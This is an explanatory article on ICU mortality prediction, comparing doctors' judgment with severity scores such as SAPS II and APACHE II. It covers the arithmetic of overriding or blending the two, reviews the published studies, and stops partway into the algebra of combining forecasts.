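# When humans should override algorithmic risk predictions: evidence from intensive care

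## How death in intensive care is predicted, and what an override is

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the part of a hospital that treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. A task force of the world federation of intensive care societies defines it as a unit that provides specialized doctors and nurses, closer monitoring than a ward can give, and several means of supporting organs while a patient's life is in danger (Marshall, Pelosi and colleagues, 2017). For example, ventilators help patients breathe, and drugs maintain their blood pressure. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* (Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues, 2005) analyzed 77,490 admissions to French ICUs. The patient died in the unit in 18% of admissions, and died before leaving the hospital in 21.5%.

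Doctors and nurses in intensive care constantly judge which patients are likely to die. Since the 1980s they have also had algorithms that predict this, first simple point scores and later statistical models and AI systems. The staff and the algorithms often disagree, and somebody has to decide which prediction to use. An override occurs when a human reviewer replaces the algorithm's prediction with their own. Overrides can correct mistakes or introduce them, so the practical problem is to tell in advance which a given override is likely to do.

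A predicted risk of death can matter when families ask whether the patient will live, and when doctors must propose limiting or stopping treatment, as they sometimes do. *Medical futility and its challenges*, a review of how clinicians decide that treatment has become pointless, says that a score can inform the family's decision once a doctor has explained what a probability is, but should not dictate it. The decision also depends on the patient's later condition and wishes, which the score does not measure. For some families, a one percent chance of survival is much better than none. Beds can also run short, as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic. *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that researchers quickly produced many models to predict COVID-19 patients' outcomes, but that most had a high risk of bias and could at best serve as a basis for further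 work.

### From measurements to a probability

A severity score is a fixed formula that turns a patient's age, illnesses and measurements into a number tied to the risk of death. The second Simplified Acute Physiology Score, or SAPS II, is one of the most widely used. Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993) presented it in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*. They built it from admissions to 137 intensive care units in 12 countries using logistic regression, a statistical method that weights the inputs to best fit the recorded deaths. The inputs are 12 bodily measurements, the patient's age, the type of admission (medical or surgical) and certain serious chronic diseases. Each input adds points according to the band it falls in, and normal values add none.

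ClinCalc's *SAPS II Calculator*, an online tool for clinicians, comes with an example patient who is very ill:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 70–74 | 15 |
| Less than 500 mL of urine in a day | 11 |
| Poor transfer of oxygen from lungs to blood | 9 |
| Medical rather than surgical admission | 6 |
| Very low bicarbonate (acid blood) | 6 |
| Raised urea (kidney waste in the blood) | 6 |
| Reduced consciousness | 5 |
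| Systolic blood pressure 70–99 | 5 |
| Heart rate 120–159 | 4 |
| Temperature 39 °C or more | 3 |
| **Total** | **70** |

A second formula converts the total into a probability by way of the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving:

log-odds = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × ln(score + 1)

For 70 points this comes to 1.646. Raising *e* to that power gives odds of about 5.19 to 1, or a predicted risk of 83.8% (5.19 ÷ 6.19). The curve is S-shaped: 29 points correspond to a 10% risk, 52 points to 50% and 77 points to 90%. In the middle of the curve, a single item can change the risk considerably. If this patient had passed a normal amount of urine, the total would have been 59 and the risk about 66%.

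The score uses the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours in the unit, meaning the one that earns the most points. A brief collapse in blood pressure on the first evening therefore counts in full even if the patient recovered within the hour. Nothing that happens on the second day or later changes the score. By then a nurse or doctor has seen how the patient responds to treatment. This is an example of unrecorded information, which is what a clinician at the bedside knows and the algorithm's inputs leave out.

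APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which Knaus, Draper and colleagues (1985), in *APACHE II*, tested on 5,815 admissions to 13 American hospitals, has the same general plan. Twelve measurements give up to 60 points, age up to 6 and chronic illness up to 5, for a maximum of 71. A panel of experts chose the items and weights, where SAPS II relied on regression. The more important difference is that an APACHE II total has no single risk attached to it. As ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* explains, the conversion also needs the reason for admission:

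log-odds = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (after emergency surgery) + a weight for the diagnosis

CCMDB's *APACHE II DX categories*, a list of those weights, gives 0 for a lung infection and −2.108 for asthma. At a score of 22, the formula gives a 42% risk of dying for a patient with the infection and 8% for a patient with asthma, so anyone who judges risk from the score alone can be wrong by a factor of five.

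A third score, SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), appears often in the later studies. It grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, and clinicians can recalculate it every day. Its designers wanted to describe organ failure, but researchers soon used it to predict death as well. *Evaluation of SOFA-based models for predicting mortality in the ICU* (2008), a review of 18 studies, found that APACHE scores did slightly better than SOFA at admission in five of six comparisons. All four studies that added SOFA measures to an admission score reported better predictions.

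### Scores for groups, used on single patients

The designers of these scores meant them for groups of patients. A hospital that takes sicker patients will have a higher death rate, so a fair comparison of two units must allow for severity. The usual measure is the standardized mortality ratio, which divides a unit's actual deaths by the number the score predicted. In *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, Moralez, Amado and colleagues (2025) give the example of a unit where 35% of patients died against a predicted 30%, a ratio of 1.17, or 17% more deaths than expected. Researchers running clinical trials also use scores to check that the patients who got a new drug were about as ill as those who did not.

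Moralez and colleagues firmly oppose using a score beyond this, whether to predict an individual's death, guide the goals of that person's care or decide who gets a bed. *Severity of illness and organ dysfunction scoring systems in pediatric critical care* gives the example of ten patients who each have an 80% risk of death. If doctors limit treatment for all ten, they all die, including the two who would have lived, and the calculation cannot identify those two.

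That is a good argument against treating a probability as an instruction, but it gives little reason to ignore the probability, because it applies just as well to a doctor who privately thinks each of the ten has an 80% chance of dying. The doctor cannot pick out the two survivors either, unless they know something the score leaves out.

A more practical objection is that people make mistakes when they calculate the scores. *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* (Booth, Short and colleagues, 2005) gave three written cases to 56 research staff, all explicitly trained in APACHE II scoring, and they got 86% of the totals wrong. On the sickest patient, whose true score was 44, 52 of the 56 were wrong, and nearly all of those scored too low. Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over a large group, but for one patient, by the APACHE II formula,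 an error of three points can turn a 50% risk into 61%. Errors do most harm near a cut-off, and at the time the US label of the sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa suggested a score of 25 as a mark of high risk. Most of the researchers worked for the drug's maker, Eli Lilly, which had a commercial reason to dislike a rule that narrowed the drug's use. Earlier studies had also found scoring errors, though smaller ones. Software that fills in the score from electronic records avoids these errors, but it samples the measurements more often, catches worse "worst values", and so tends to predict more deaths than hand charting does.

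The dispute remains unresolved. *Algorithmic prognostication in critical care* (2021), a review, concluded that after decades of severity scores, no one had shown that they predict well for individual patients or improve their outcomes. But clinicians must still make decisions about individuals, with or without a score, and their own predictions need the same scrutiny.

### Measuring how good a prediction is

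Five invented patients are enough to show most of what researchers measure.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | died | 0.04 |
| B | 60% | survived | 0.36 |
| C | 40% | died | 0.36 |
| D | 30% | survived | 0.09 |
| E | 10% | survived | 0.01 |

Discrimination is how well predictions separate patients who die from those who survive. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Patients A and C died and B, D and E survived, which makes six pairs of one death and one survivor. A ranks above all three survivors, and C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SAPS II reached 0.86 on the patients its developers had set aside for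 testing, so it ranked about one pair in seven wrongly. That is impressive for a formula simple enough for a clerk to fill in, but it also explains why Moralez and colleagues say that scores separate individuals poorly. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.79 for the revised SOFA and 0.77 for the old one, so newer scores are not always much better.

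The AUC depends only on the order of the patients. Halving every risk in the table would leave it at 0.83, but the predictions would then be far too low. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 30 of 100 patients given a 30% risk die. If only 15 die, the predictions are twice as high as they should be, however well they rank patients.

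SAPS II ranked the French patients by risk as well as ever, with an AUC of 0.858, but only 84 died for every 100 deaths it predicted. Le Gall and colleagues then used data from these patients to re-estimate the three constants in the conversion formula. Total deaths now matched the prediction almost exactly, and the AUC stayed the same because a higher score still meant a higher risk. The new constants lower the prediction for the patient with 70 points from 84% to 68%, so a doctor in Paris who thought 84% was too high for such a patient would have had good reason.

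The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. For patient A the difference is 0.8 − 1, which squares to 0.04. The average across the five patients is 0.172. Predicting the group's actual death rate of 40% for every patient would score 0.24, which is worse. Halving all the predicted risks raises the score to 0.223 but leaves the AUC unchanged.

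Doctors often predict in words or with a simple yes or no, and the likelihood ratio is useful for assessing such predictions. It is the factor by which a prediction should multiply the odds of the outcome. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die, and a doctor had predicted death for 12 of those 20 (60%) and for 8 of the 80 survivors (10%). The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6. The odds of death before the prediction were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. This matches the example, where the doctor predicted death for 20 patients (12 + 8) and 12 of them died. In a unit where only 5% of patients die, the same ratio would raise the risk to just 24%, so most patients predicted to die would survive, even though the prediction is strong evidence.

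### Override, blend, or decide alone

A hospital can combine human judgment with an algorithm in different ways, and studies of one arrangement provide little evidence about another.

With an override, the algorithm's prediction stands unless the reviewer replaces it with their own. With a blend, a formula combines the two predictions, for instance by averaging them, and the reviewer can't change the weights in a particular case. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) cites a business study's recommendation of "50% model and 50% manager". If a doctor thinks the patient with the 84% prediction has a 60% risk, that formula gives 72%.

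In the remaining arrangement, the clinician looks at the algorithm's output and then decides alone. The output has no fixed weight and is not the default, so the clinician may follow it, give it a little weight or ignore it. Most software that displays a risk on a screen works this way, but Dawes and colleagues were critical of the approach. In the few settings where researchers had tried it, people who saw a statistical prediction and could adjust it did worse than the prediction alone. In one experiment, researchers told people that a simple rule picked the winner of a baseball award 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher by always following it. Predicting a baseball award is very different from predicting whether a ventilated patient will die, and Dawes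 and colleagues themselves regretted how few settings anyone had studied.

### When an override helps

Take predictions in yes/no form: this patient will die in the hospital, or will not. If the reviewer and the algorithm disagree, exactly one of them is right. Each override therefore either turns a wrong prediction into a right one or does the reverse. Suppose that a reviewer overrides *k* predictions and is right in a share *q* of them. The overrides gain *qk* correct predictions and lose (1 − *q*)*k*, so the net change is

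(2*q* − 1) × *k*

which is positive only if *q* is more than one half. An override policy helps only if the human is right in more than half of the cases overridden. The reviewer's accuracy on all the other patients does not enter into it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, an algorithm is right for 800. The reviewer disagrees with it on 200 patients and is right in 90 of those cases.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
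|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | 690 | 110 |
| **Algorithm wrong** | 90 | 110 |

If the reviewer overrides all 200, the hospital gains 90 correct predictions and loses 110, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The reviewer would have scored the same 78% without the algorithm (690 + 90 = 780), because someone who overrides at every disagreement ends up with their own answer on every patient.

Suppose instead that the reviewer overrides only the 60 of the 200 they feel sure about, and is right on 45. This corrects 45 predictions and spoils 15, raising accuracy to 83%, even though the reviewer is less accurate than the algorithm overall. They would have been right on only 45, or 32%, of the 140 disagreements they left alone, so holding back was as valuable as stepping in. A reviewer who knew exactly when to intervene would override only the 90 disagreements where they were right, and reach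 89%. Overriding cannot raise accuracy further, because the reviewer and the algorithm make the same error on the remaining 110 patients, and no disagreement prompts anyone to look again at these shared errors.

The same arithmetic applies to the baseball result. People who could depart from the rule were less accurate than the rule, so their departures must on average have been right less than half the time.

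Dawes and colleagues found that formulas consistently did better than people when both used the same data. The few exceptions, several of them medical, came from studies in which the clinician had more information than the formula. A reviewer might therefore look for successful overrides among cases where the doctor knew something the formula left out. For example, among the French patients admitted for a drug overdose, only 21 died for every 100 deaths that SAPS II predicted. The score has no entry for overdose, so a doctor who knew of one had good reason to lower the prediction. When Le Gall and colleagues added overdose and five other simple facts to the formula, predicted deaths in this group nearly matched actual deaths. A doctor who still lowered the prediction would then have counted the overdose twice.

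The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which few families would accept. Suppose that wrongly predicting death is four times as bad as wrongly predicting survival. A reviewer who changes "will die" to "will survive" then needs to be right more than 20% of the time, and one who changes "will survive" to "will die" needs to be right more than 80% of the time. Measured accuracy can also be misleading, because a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support, which can contribute to the patient's death, and the prediction is then counted as correct.

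Most algorithms give a percentage, which changes the test slightly. By the Brier score, replacing the algorithm's percentage with the reviewer's helps, on average, when the reviewer's is closer to the rate at which such patients actually die. The original SAPS II, for example, gives the earlier patient with 70 points an 84% risk of death. If the true risk is the French figure of 68%, a reviewer who says 60% is off by 8 percentage points and the algorithm by 16, so the override improves the prediction. A reviewer who says 40% is also right that the algorithm's figure is too high, but is off by 28 percentage points, so the override makes the prediction worse.

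## Doctors against severity scores in twelve early studies

Knowing whether doctors or severity scores predict deaths better on their own helps in deciding when a doctor should override a score. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared the two by asking doctors which of their patients will die and calculating scores for the same patients. Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues searched medical databases up to 2005 for their review, *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006), and found 12 studies that compared ICU doctors' predictions for critically ill adults with those of a score, a computer model or a prediction rule. All 12 were observational and of moderate quality.

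Doctors predicted outcomes better than the scores in the first 24 hours. Across seven of the studies, the pooled AUC was 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for the scores. This means that when comparing a patient who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, doctors ranked the two wrongly 15% of the time and the scores 37%.

In these comparisons, doctors and scores made separate predictions, so no doctor overrode a score. The results are still relevant to overrides because, when predictions are yes/no, a doctor who is right more often than the score overall must also be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. How far above half depends on the size of the doctors' lead, and the review contains two very different estimates of that lead.

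### A large gap and a small one

Both estimates use the diagnostic odds ratio, which sums up the accuracy of a yes/no prediction in one number. It is the odds of a "will die" prediction among patients who died, divided by the same odds among survivors. A prediction no better than chance has a ratio of 1. In the earlier example, the doctor predicted death for 12 of the 20 patients who died and 8 of the 80 who survived. The odds are 12 to 8 (1.5) among the patients who died and 8 to 72 (0.11) among the survivors, so the diagnostic odds ratio is 13.5.

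In the seven pooled studies, the ratio was 12.43 for doctors (95% confidence interval 5.47 to 27.11) and 2.25 for scores (0.78 to 6.52). The interval for scores includes 1, so on this evidence alone the scores might have been no better than chance. The doctors' ratio was 5.5 times the scores' ratio, but when Sinuff and colleagues combined all 12 studies, it was only 1.92 times as large (1.19 to 3.08).

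For a predictor that recognizes deaths and survivals equally well, the doctors' diagnostic odds ratio of 12.43 means being right about 78% of patients, and the scores' 2.25 means being right about 60%. If the doctors stay at 78% but their odds ratio is only 1.92 times the scores', the scores rise to 72%. Sinuff and colleagues derived the odds ratios for the seven studies from the AUCs. Reversing the standard conversion with the smaller ratio of 1.92 gives the scores an AUC of about 0.78 instead of 0.63, against the doctors' 0.85.

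Suppose that doctors and a severity score disagree about 300 of 1,000 patients. If the doctors predict correctly for 78% of all patients and the score for 60%, the doctors are right in 240 of the disagreements, or 80%. If the score instead predicts correctly for 72%, the doctors are right in 180, or 60%. Replacing the score's prediction with the doctors' raises accuracy in both cases, but in the second, two overrides in five introduce an error. If wrongly predicting death is four times as bad as wrongly predicting survival, changing "will survive" to "will die" is justified only when the doctors are right in more than 80% of disagreements, and neither figure exceeds that.

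The smaller estimate is probably nearer the truth. It rests on all 12 studies, and it fits better with what individual studies found.

### The original comparisons

McClish and Powell (1989), in *How Well Can Physicians Estimate Mortality in a Medical Intensive Care Unit?*, compared doctors' predictions for 523 patients with those of a logistic regression model based on APACHE II. Medical units mainly treat illnesses such as pneumonia and liver failure, while surgical units care for patients after operations. Brannen, Godfrey and Goetter (1989), in *Prediction of outcome from critical illness*, also tested doctors against APACHE II in a medical unit. Kruse, Thill-Baharozian and Carlson (1988) made a similar comparison for 366 patients. Scholz and colleagues (2004) used SAPS II instead, with 412 patients in Germany.

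Rahmatinejad, Peiravi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, list the results of these and other comparisons:

| Study | Patients | Died | Score's AUC | Doctors' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse and colleagues | 366 | 40% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| McClish and Powell | 523 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Brannen | 215 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
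| Scholz and colleagues | 412 | 18% | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The row for Brannen is slightly uncertain. The list includes a 1989 study of 215 patients that appears to be this one, and gives its AUCs as 80 and 90.

The doctors' lead in these four comparisons ranges from 0 to 0.10. The gap of 0.07 implied by all 12 studies falls within that range, but the gap of 0.22 from the seven pooled studies is more than double the largest of the four. All the severity scores here did much better than 0.63.

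In McClish and Powell's unit, doctors were better than the model at telling which of two patients was in more danger, but for patients in the middle of the risk range, the model's percentages were closer to the actual death rates. A doctor there who changed the model's ranking of patients was therefore likely to improve it, but had less reason for confidence when replacing a mid-range estimate such as 50%.

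*Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit* (2018) found the reverse, though it is older than its online date suggests (its newest reference is from 1990). Doctors and nurses made estimates several times during each patient's stay. The doctors' percentages tended to be better calibrated than APACHE II's, and APACHE II was slightly better at discrimination, but overall the two did not differ significantly. The staff consistently underestimated survival. It is hard to draw a general rule from these two units, because their results conflict on whether doctors are better at calibration or discrimination.

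Brannen and co-authors found that doctors predicted significantly better than APACHE II, but that the score was still informative. They thought it might be most useful for supporting the doctor's judgment in patients with a predicted risk below 30%. A low score might therefore be a reason for a pessimistic doctor to hesitate, even in a unit where doctors usually predict better than the score.

The pattern of modest leads continued into the 1990s. In *Predicting outcome in intensive therapy units*, Marks, Simons and colleagues (1991) had a doctor and a nurse predict the outcome of 568 medical and surgical patients on admission, 260 of whom died. The staff again did better than APACHE II. Sinuff and colleagues judged the overall accuracy of both doctors and scores to be only moderate, and concluded that predictions made in the first 24 hours have limited use in deciding on treatment.

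### Meehl's broken leg

Even a modest lead for doctors is surprising given the wider research on expert judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgment with formulas as ways of combining facts into a forecast. By then, about 20 studies had tested the two against each other on matters such as how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment, and the formula equaled or beat the clinician in every one.

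Later research mostly supported this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In most of the others, formulas and experts were about equally accurate, which matters because a formula is usually cheaper. In a preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl summarized this evidence by saying that at most 5% of 136 studies favored the clinician.

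Meehl did allow for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, based on the professor's age, field and personality. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but we don't need statistics to know that this one will keep the professor home.

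An intensive care equivalent might be a patient whose first-day measurements are only mildly abnormal, but whose scan shows that most of the bowel has died and surgeons cannot repair it. SAPS II does not include scan results, so the doctor should override the score without waiting for a trial.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl answered in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts see broken legs too often. They did not deny that real ones exist, but argued that people who are free to depart from a formula find so many exceptions that their mistaken departures outnumber the correct ones. Surprisingly few false exceptions can produce this result. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 predictions right, and ten of its errors involve a fact as decisive as the broken leg. A reviewer who overrides only those ten gains ten correct predictions. If the reviewer also mistakes 40 ordinary cases for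 exceptions and overrides them, the formula will have been right about some 36 of them. The 50 overrides then correct 14 predictions and spoil 36, so the number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 878 even though the reviewer spotted every genuine broken leg.

A better formula makes this problem worse because an override is then more likely to replace a correct prediction. This problem also makes memorable successes poor evidence that overriding helps overall, since the reviewer in the example could truthfully describe ten of them.

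Broken legs, the rare facts that a score leaves out, cannot explain much of the doctors' lead in intensive care, however. A fact that applies to one patient in a hundred has little effect on an AUC calculated over all patients. The doctors' AUC was 0.85 and the scores' was 0.78, so the doctors must have ranked many ordinary patients better than the scores did. SAPS II omitted drug overdoses, which were common enough for Le Gall and colleagues to add them to the formula. An omission like that gives doctors an advantage until someone corrects it.

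### What gave doctors their lead

Doctors probably outperformed the scores because they had unrecorded information, such as how the patient lived before the illness and whether the first treatments were working. Extra information also explained the few cases in which Dawes and colleagues found that clinicians did better.

Rahmatinejad and colleagues came close to testing this, but in an emergency department rather than an ICU. Five final-year emergency medicine residents at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran, estimated the risk of in-hospital death for 2,205 patients right after the first examination, before they had any laboratory results or CT scans. The study compared their estimates with two scores. The quick SOFA (qSOFA) gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness. The modified SOFA (mSOFA) grades several organ systems and includes a blood test of kidney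 function.

The residents had little of their usual information advantage, and they did no better than the severity scores. Their AUC was 0.68, against 0.70 for qSOFA, a difference well within chance. The modified SOFA did significantly better than both, at 0.74, but it used a blood result that the residents didn't have.

The residents had taken a history and examined the patient, while qSOFA consists of three yes/no items that a nurse could check in a couple of minutes. The residents' extra information therefore did not automatically make their predictions better. Kruse's result suggests the same, because ICU doctors with full access to their patients only tied with APACHE II.

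The residents' percentages were also poor. Of the 67 patients they gave a risk above 60%, 29 (43%) died. The paper gives their Brier score as 0.15 in its abstract and 0.165 in its detailed results. Giving every patient the group's average risk of 19.3% would have scored 0.156, so the residents' individual estimates were roughly no better as probabilities, though they did contain some information about who was sicker. The severity scores had an unfair advantage on this measure because the researchers converted them to probabilities using the same patients. The conversion did not affect the AUCs.

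Another possible explanation is that the early studies compared doctors with weak scores. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the algorithm used. The clearest example in Rahmatinejad and colleagues' list is a 2021 study by van Doorn and colleagues of emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors' predictions had an AUC of 0.73, which was better than one simple emergency score (0.64), roughly equal to SOFA (0.75) and clearly worse than a machine-learning model (0.85). Similarly, when Knaus and colleagues compared clinicians with the newer APACHE III in 1991, the score performed slightly better.

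Patrício, Marques and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting hospital mortality*, also found that a score predicted better than doctors. In a mixed medical and surgical ICU in Porto, SAPS II had an AUC of 0.84. Consultants (the senior doctors) had 0.77, residents 0.67 and nurses 0.62, differences that the researchers linked partly to ICU experience. With only 72 patients, of whom 18 died, the study was too small to show a clear reversal of the earlier findings. The 95% confidence interval was 0.74 to 0.95 for SAPS II and 0.63 to 0.91 for the consultants, so the consultants could easily have been as good as the score or better.

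The Porto result suggests that the same formula can perform well in one hospital and only moderately well in another, since SAPS II scored 0.75 in the German study and doctors scored 0.84. Even in Porto, the formula may have ranked patients well but overestimated their risk. The average SAPS II score there was 47, which the original formula converts to a risk of about 40%, yet 25% of the patients died. If the unit had used those percentages unadjusted, a consultant would have been right to lower many of them without changing how the patients were ranked.

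The choice of cut-off can distort comparisons too. To compare a score with a doctor's yes/no prediction, researchers have to decide how high a risk counts as a prediction of death. Go back to the doctor whose diagnostic odds ratio was 13.5, and suppose that a score rates the same 100 patients:

| Prediction of death | Among 20 deaths | Among 80 survivors | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
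| Doctor | 12 | 8 | 13.5 |
| Score, risk above 30% | 16 | 20 | 12.0 |
| Score, risk above 70% | 6 | 2 | 16.7 |

The doctor beats the score at one cut-off and loses to it at the other, although neither set of predictions has changed. Cut-offs may partly explain the scores' result of 0.63 in the seven pooled studies, since summary curves of this kind are usually fitted to yes/no results. They do not explain all of the doctors' lead, because McClish and Powell's AUCs used the full range of predictions and the doctors were still ahead by 0.06.

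Another objection is that doctors can make their own predictions come true by withdrawing treatment from patients they expect to die. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* found that doctors withdrew life support more often when they had predicted a chance of survival below 10%. None of the severity scores in these comparisons had a similar chance to affect the outcome.

### Beyond the ICU, and beyond death

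Across medicine as a whole, clinicians and prediction models perform about equally well. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared the two for various outcomes. The median AUC was 0.71 for clinicians and 0.73 for models. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, clinicians did better in 35, and models did better in 31. Models were better calibrated in all four studies that compared calibration. The evidence is weak, since 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, and it gives little support to a general policy of trusting either clinicians or models over the other. Doctors seem more justified in changing a model's ranking of patients than in replacing its percentages with their own.

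Whether clinicians or scores predict better may also depend on the outcome being predicted. *Performance of early warning and risk stratification scores versus clinical judgement* (2022), a Dutch review by Veldhuis, Ridderikhof and colleagues, covered six studies of 6,419 emergency patients. Clinicians and scores predicted death about equally well, but clinicians were significantly better at predicting who would need intensive care in both studies that examined this. In one of these, described in Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Clinical judgement superior to risk-stratification for identifying ICU admission*, clinicians identified 91% of the sepsis patients who went to an ICU and correctly ruled out 71% of those who did not, better than two sepsis scores.

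That may well be a real skill. Emergency doctors see many patients who will need a ventilator within hours, and a score built to predict death was not designed to find them. But ICU admission, unlike most deaths, depends on a doctor's decision. A doctor who thinks a patient needs intensive care may ask for a bed and get one, and the study then counts the prediction as correct. The same problem affects the review's finding that nurses did better than an early warning score on severe adverse events, because those events included ICU admission. The nurses raised fewer false alarms, flagging about 6% of the patients who had no such event, compared with 12% for the score. Some of that advantage could be because nurses knew which patients the doctors already planned to move to the ICU.

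## SUPPORT: blending doctors' estimates with a statistical model

When doctors and an algorithm predict about equally well, combining their predictions can help more than choosing between them. The best-known evidence comes from SUPPORT, an American project. Knaus and Lynn (2020) describe its two phases in *Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatment*. From 1989 to 1991, researchers observed seriously ill patients in five academic medical centers. From 1992 to 1994, they enrolled more patients at the same centers and ran a trial. Every patient had at least one of nine conditions, among them acute respiratory failure, coma, lung cancer, and sepsis with multiple organ failure. Many spent time in intensive care, but the study was not limited to ICU patients.

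In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) built a model of survival over 180 days from 4,301 patients in the observation phase and tested it on 4,028 patients in the trial phase. Its inputs were the patient's diagnosis, age, days in the hospital before joining the study, cancer, neurologic function, and 11 bodily measurements taken on day 3. The researchers also interviewed the patients' doctors on day 3 to get their own estimates.

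This timing made the comparison fairer than most earlier ones. SAPS II uses data only from the first 24 hours, but in SUPPORT the model's measurements were as recent as the doctor's impressions.

On the test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.78. The doctors ranked patients equally well, but their percentages were slightly less well calibrated, so overriding the model for every patient would not have improved the predictions. Blending the two estimates raised the AUC to 0.82. The share of patient pairs ranked wrongly fell from 22% to 18%, which removed almost a fifth of the model's ranking errors.

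Knaus and colleagues also replaced the model's physiology score with the one from APACHE III, and the AUC stayed at 0.78. Adding the doctors' estimates did improve the model, which suggests that the doctors provided more than another way of scoring the same kind of measurements.

Doctors' estimates may have improved the model because the doctors knew how the patient would be treated. In *Prediction of Survival for Older Hospitalized Patients* (2000), Teno, Harrell and colleagues built a similar model for 1,266 patients aged 80 or over. The doctor's prognosis again improved the predictions. So did the doctor's belief about what care the patient wanted, but the patient's actual preferences did not. A doctor who believes that a patient wants only comfort care will probably treat that patient less aggressively, whether or not the belief is correct. Some of what doctors add to a model may therefore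 be information about their own future decisions.

### Daily predictions in the ICU

The SUPPORT comparison used one estimate per patient, but intensive care staff revise their expectations every day. *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* (2013) tested blending with repeated estimates in a university hospital. The researchers built logistic regression models for each day from day 2 to day 7 of an ICU stay to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital.

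The simplest version of the model used the SAPS II score at admission and patterns in the daily SOFA scores. A computer search found the patterns, and each was recorded as present or absent. A second version added the mean, the maximum and the change in the SOFA scores so far. The blend added the same three summaries of the doctors' predictions of death. For example, if the doctors had put a patient's risk at 20%, 30% and 60% on successive days, the blend would use the mean of 37%, the maximum of 60%, and the rise.

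Doctors ranked patients significantly better than the models without their opinions, while the Brier scores were similar. The blend was significantly better than either on both measures. An earlier version of the work, by Minne, de Jonge and Abu-Hanna (2011), in *Repeated Prognosis in the Intensive Care*, had shown a larger improvement:

| Version and measure | Models | Doctors | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
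| 2011, AUC | 0.70–0.80 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.81–0.88 |
| 2011, Brier score | 0.14–0.19 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.11–0.15 |
| 2013, AUC | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.80–0.83 |
| 2013, Brier score | 0.16–0.18 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.13–0.16 |

The ranges cover the different days of the stay. The 2013 figures are safer to rely on, and in them the blend's AUC is only a few hundredths higher than the doctors'. Neither version tested the blend in another hospital. Some of the improvement may also come from averaging the doctors' predictions over several days, which reduces the effect of an occasional bad guess, rather than from SOFA. A formula that used only the doctors' past predictions might therefore also have beaten their latest one.

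Still, the result complements SUPPORT's. In SUPPORT, the model and the doctors ranked patients equally well. Here the model ranked them clearly worse than the doctors did, yet it improved the doctors' predictions anyway.

### Why a weaker predictor can still help

The explanation comes from economic forecasting. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Reid and the team of Bates and Granger with developing, in the late 1960s, the first general method for combining forecasts in the best proportions. Bates and Granger's example combined two statistical forecasts of the miles airline passengers flew in 1953, but the same algebra works for a doctor's estimate and a model's.

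Let *w* be the weight on the human's prediction, so that the model's gets 1 − *w*:

blend = *w* × human + (1 − *w*) × model

An error here is the gap between a predicted risk and the patient's true risk. Write s_m for the spread (standard deviation) of the model's errors, s_h for the spread of the human's, and *r* for the correlation between them. If *r* is 0, the two sets of errors are unrelated. If it is 1, they rise and fall together exactly. The blend's error is a weighted mix of the two errors, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give its variance:

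variance = *w*² s_h² + (1 − *w*)² s_m² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *r* s_m s_h

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom:

best *w* = (s_m² − *r* s_m s_h) ÷ (s_m² + s_h² − 2*r* s_m s_h)

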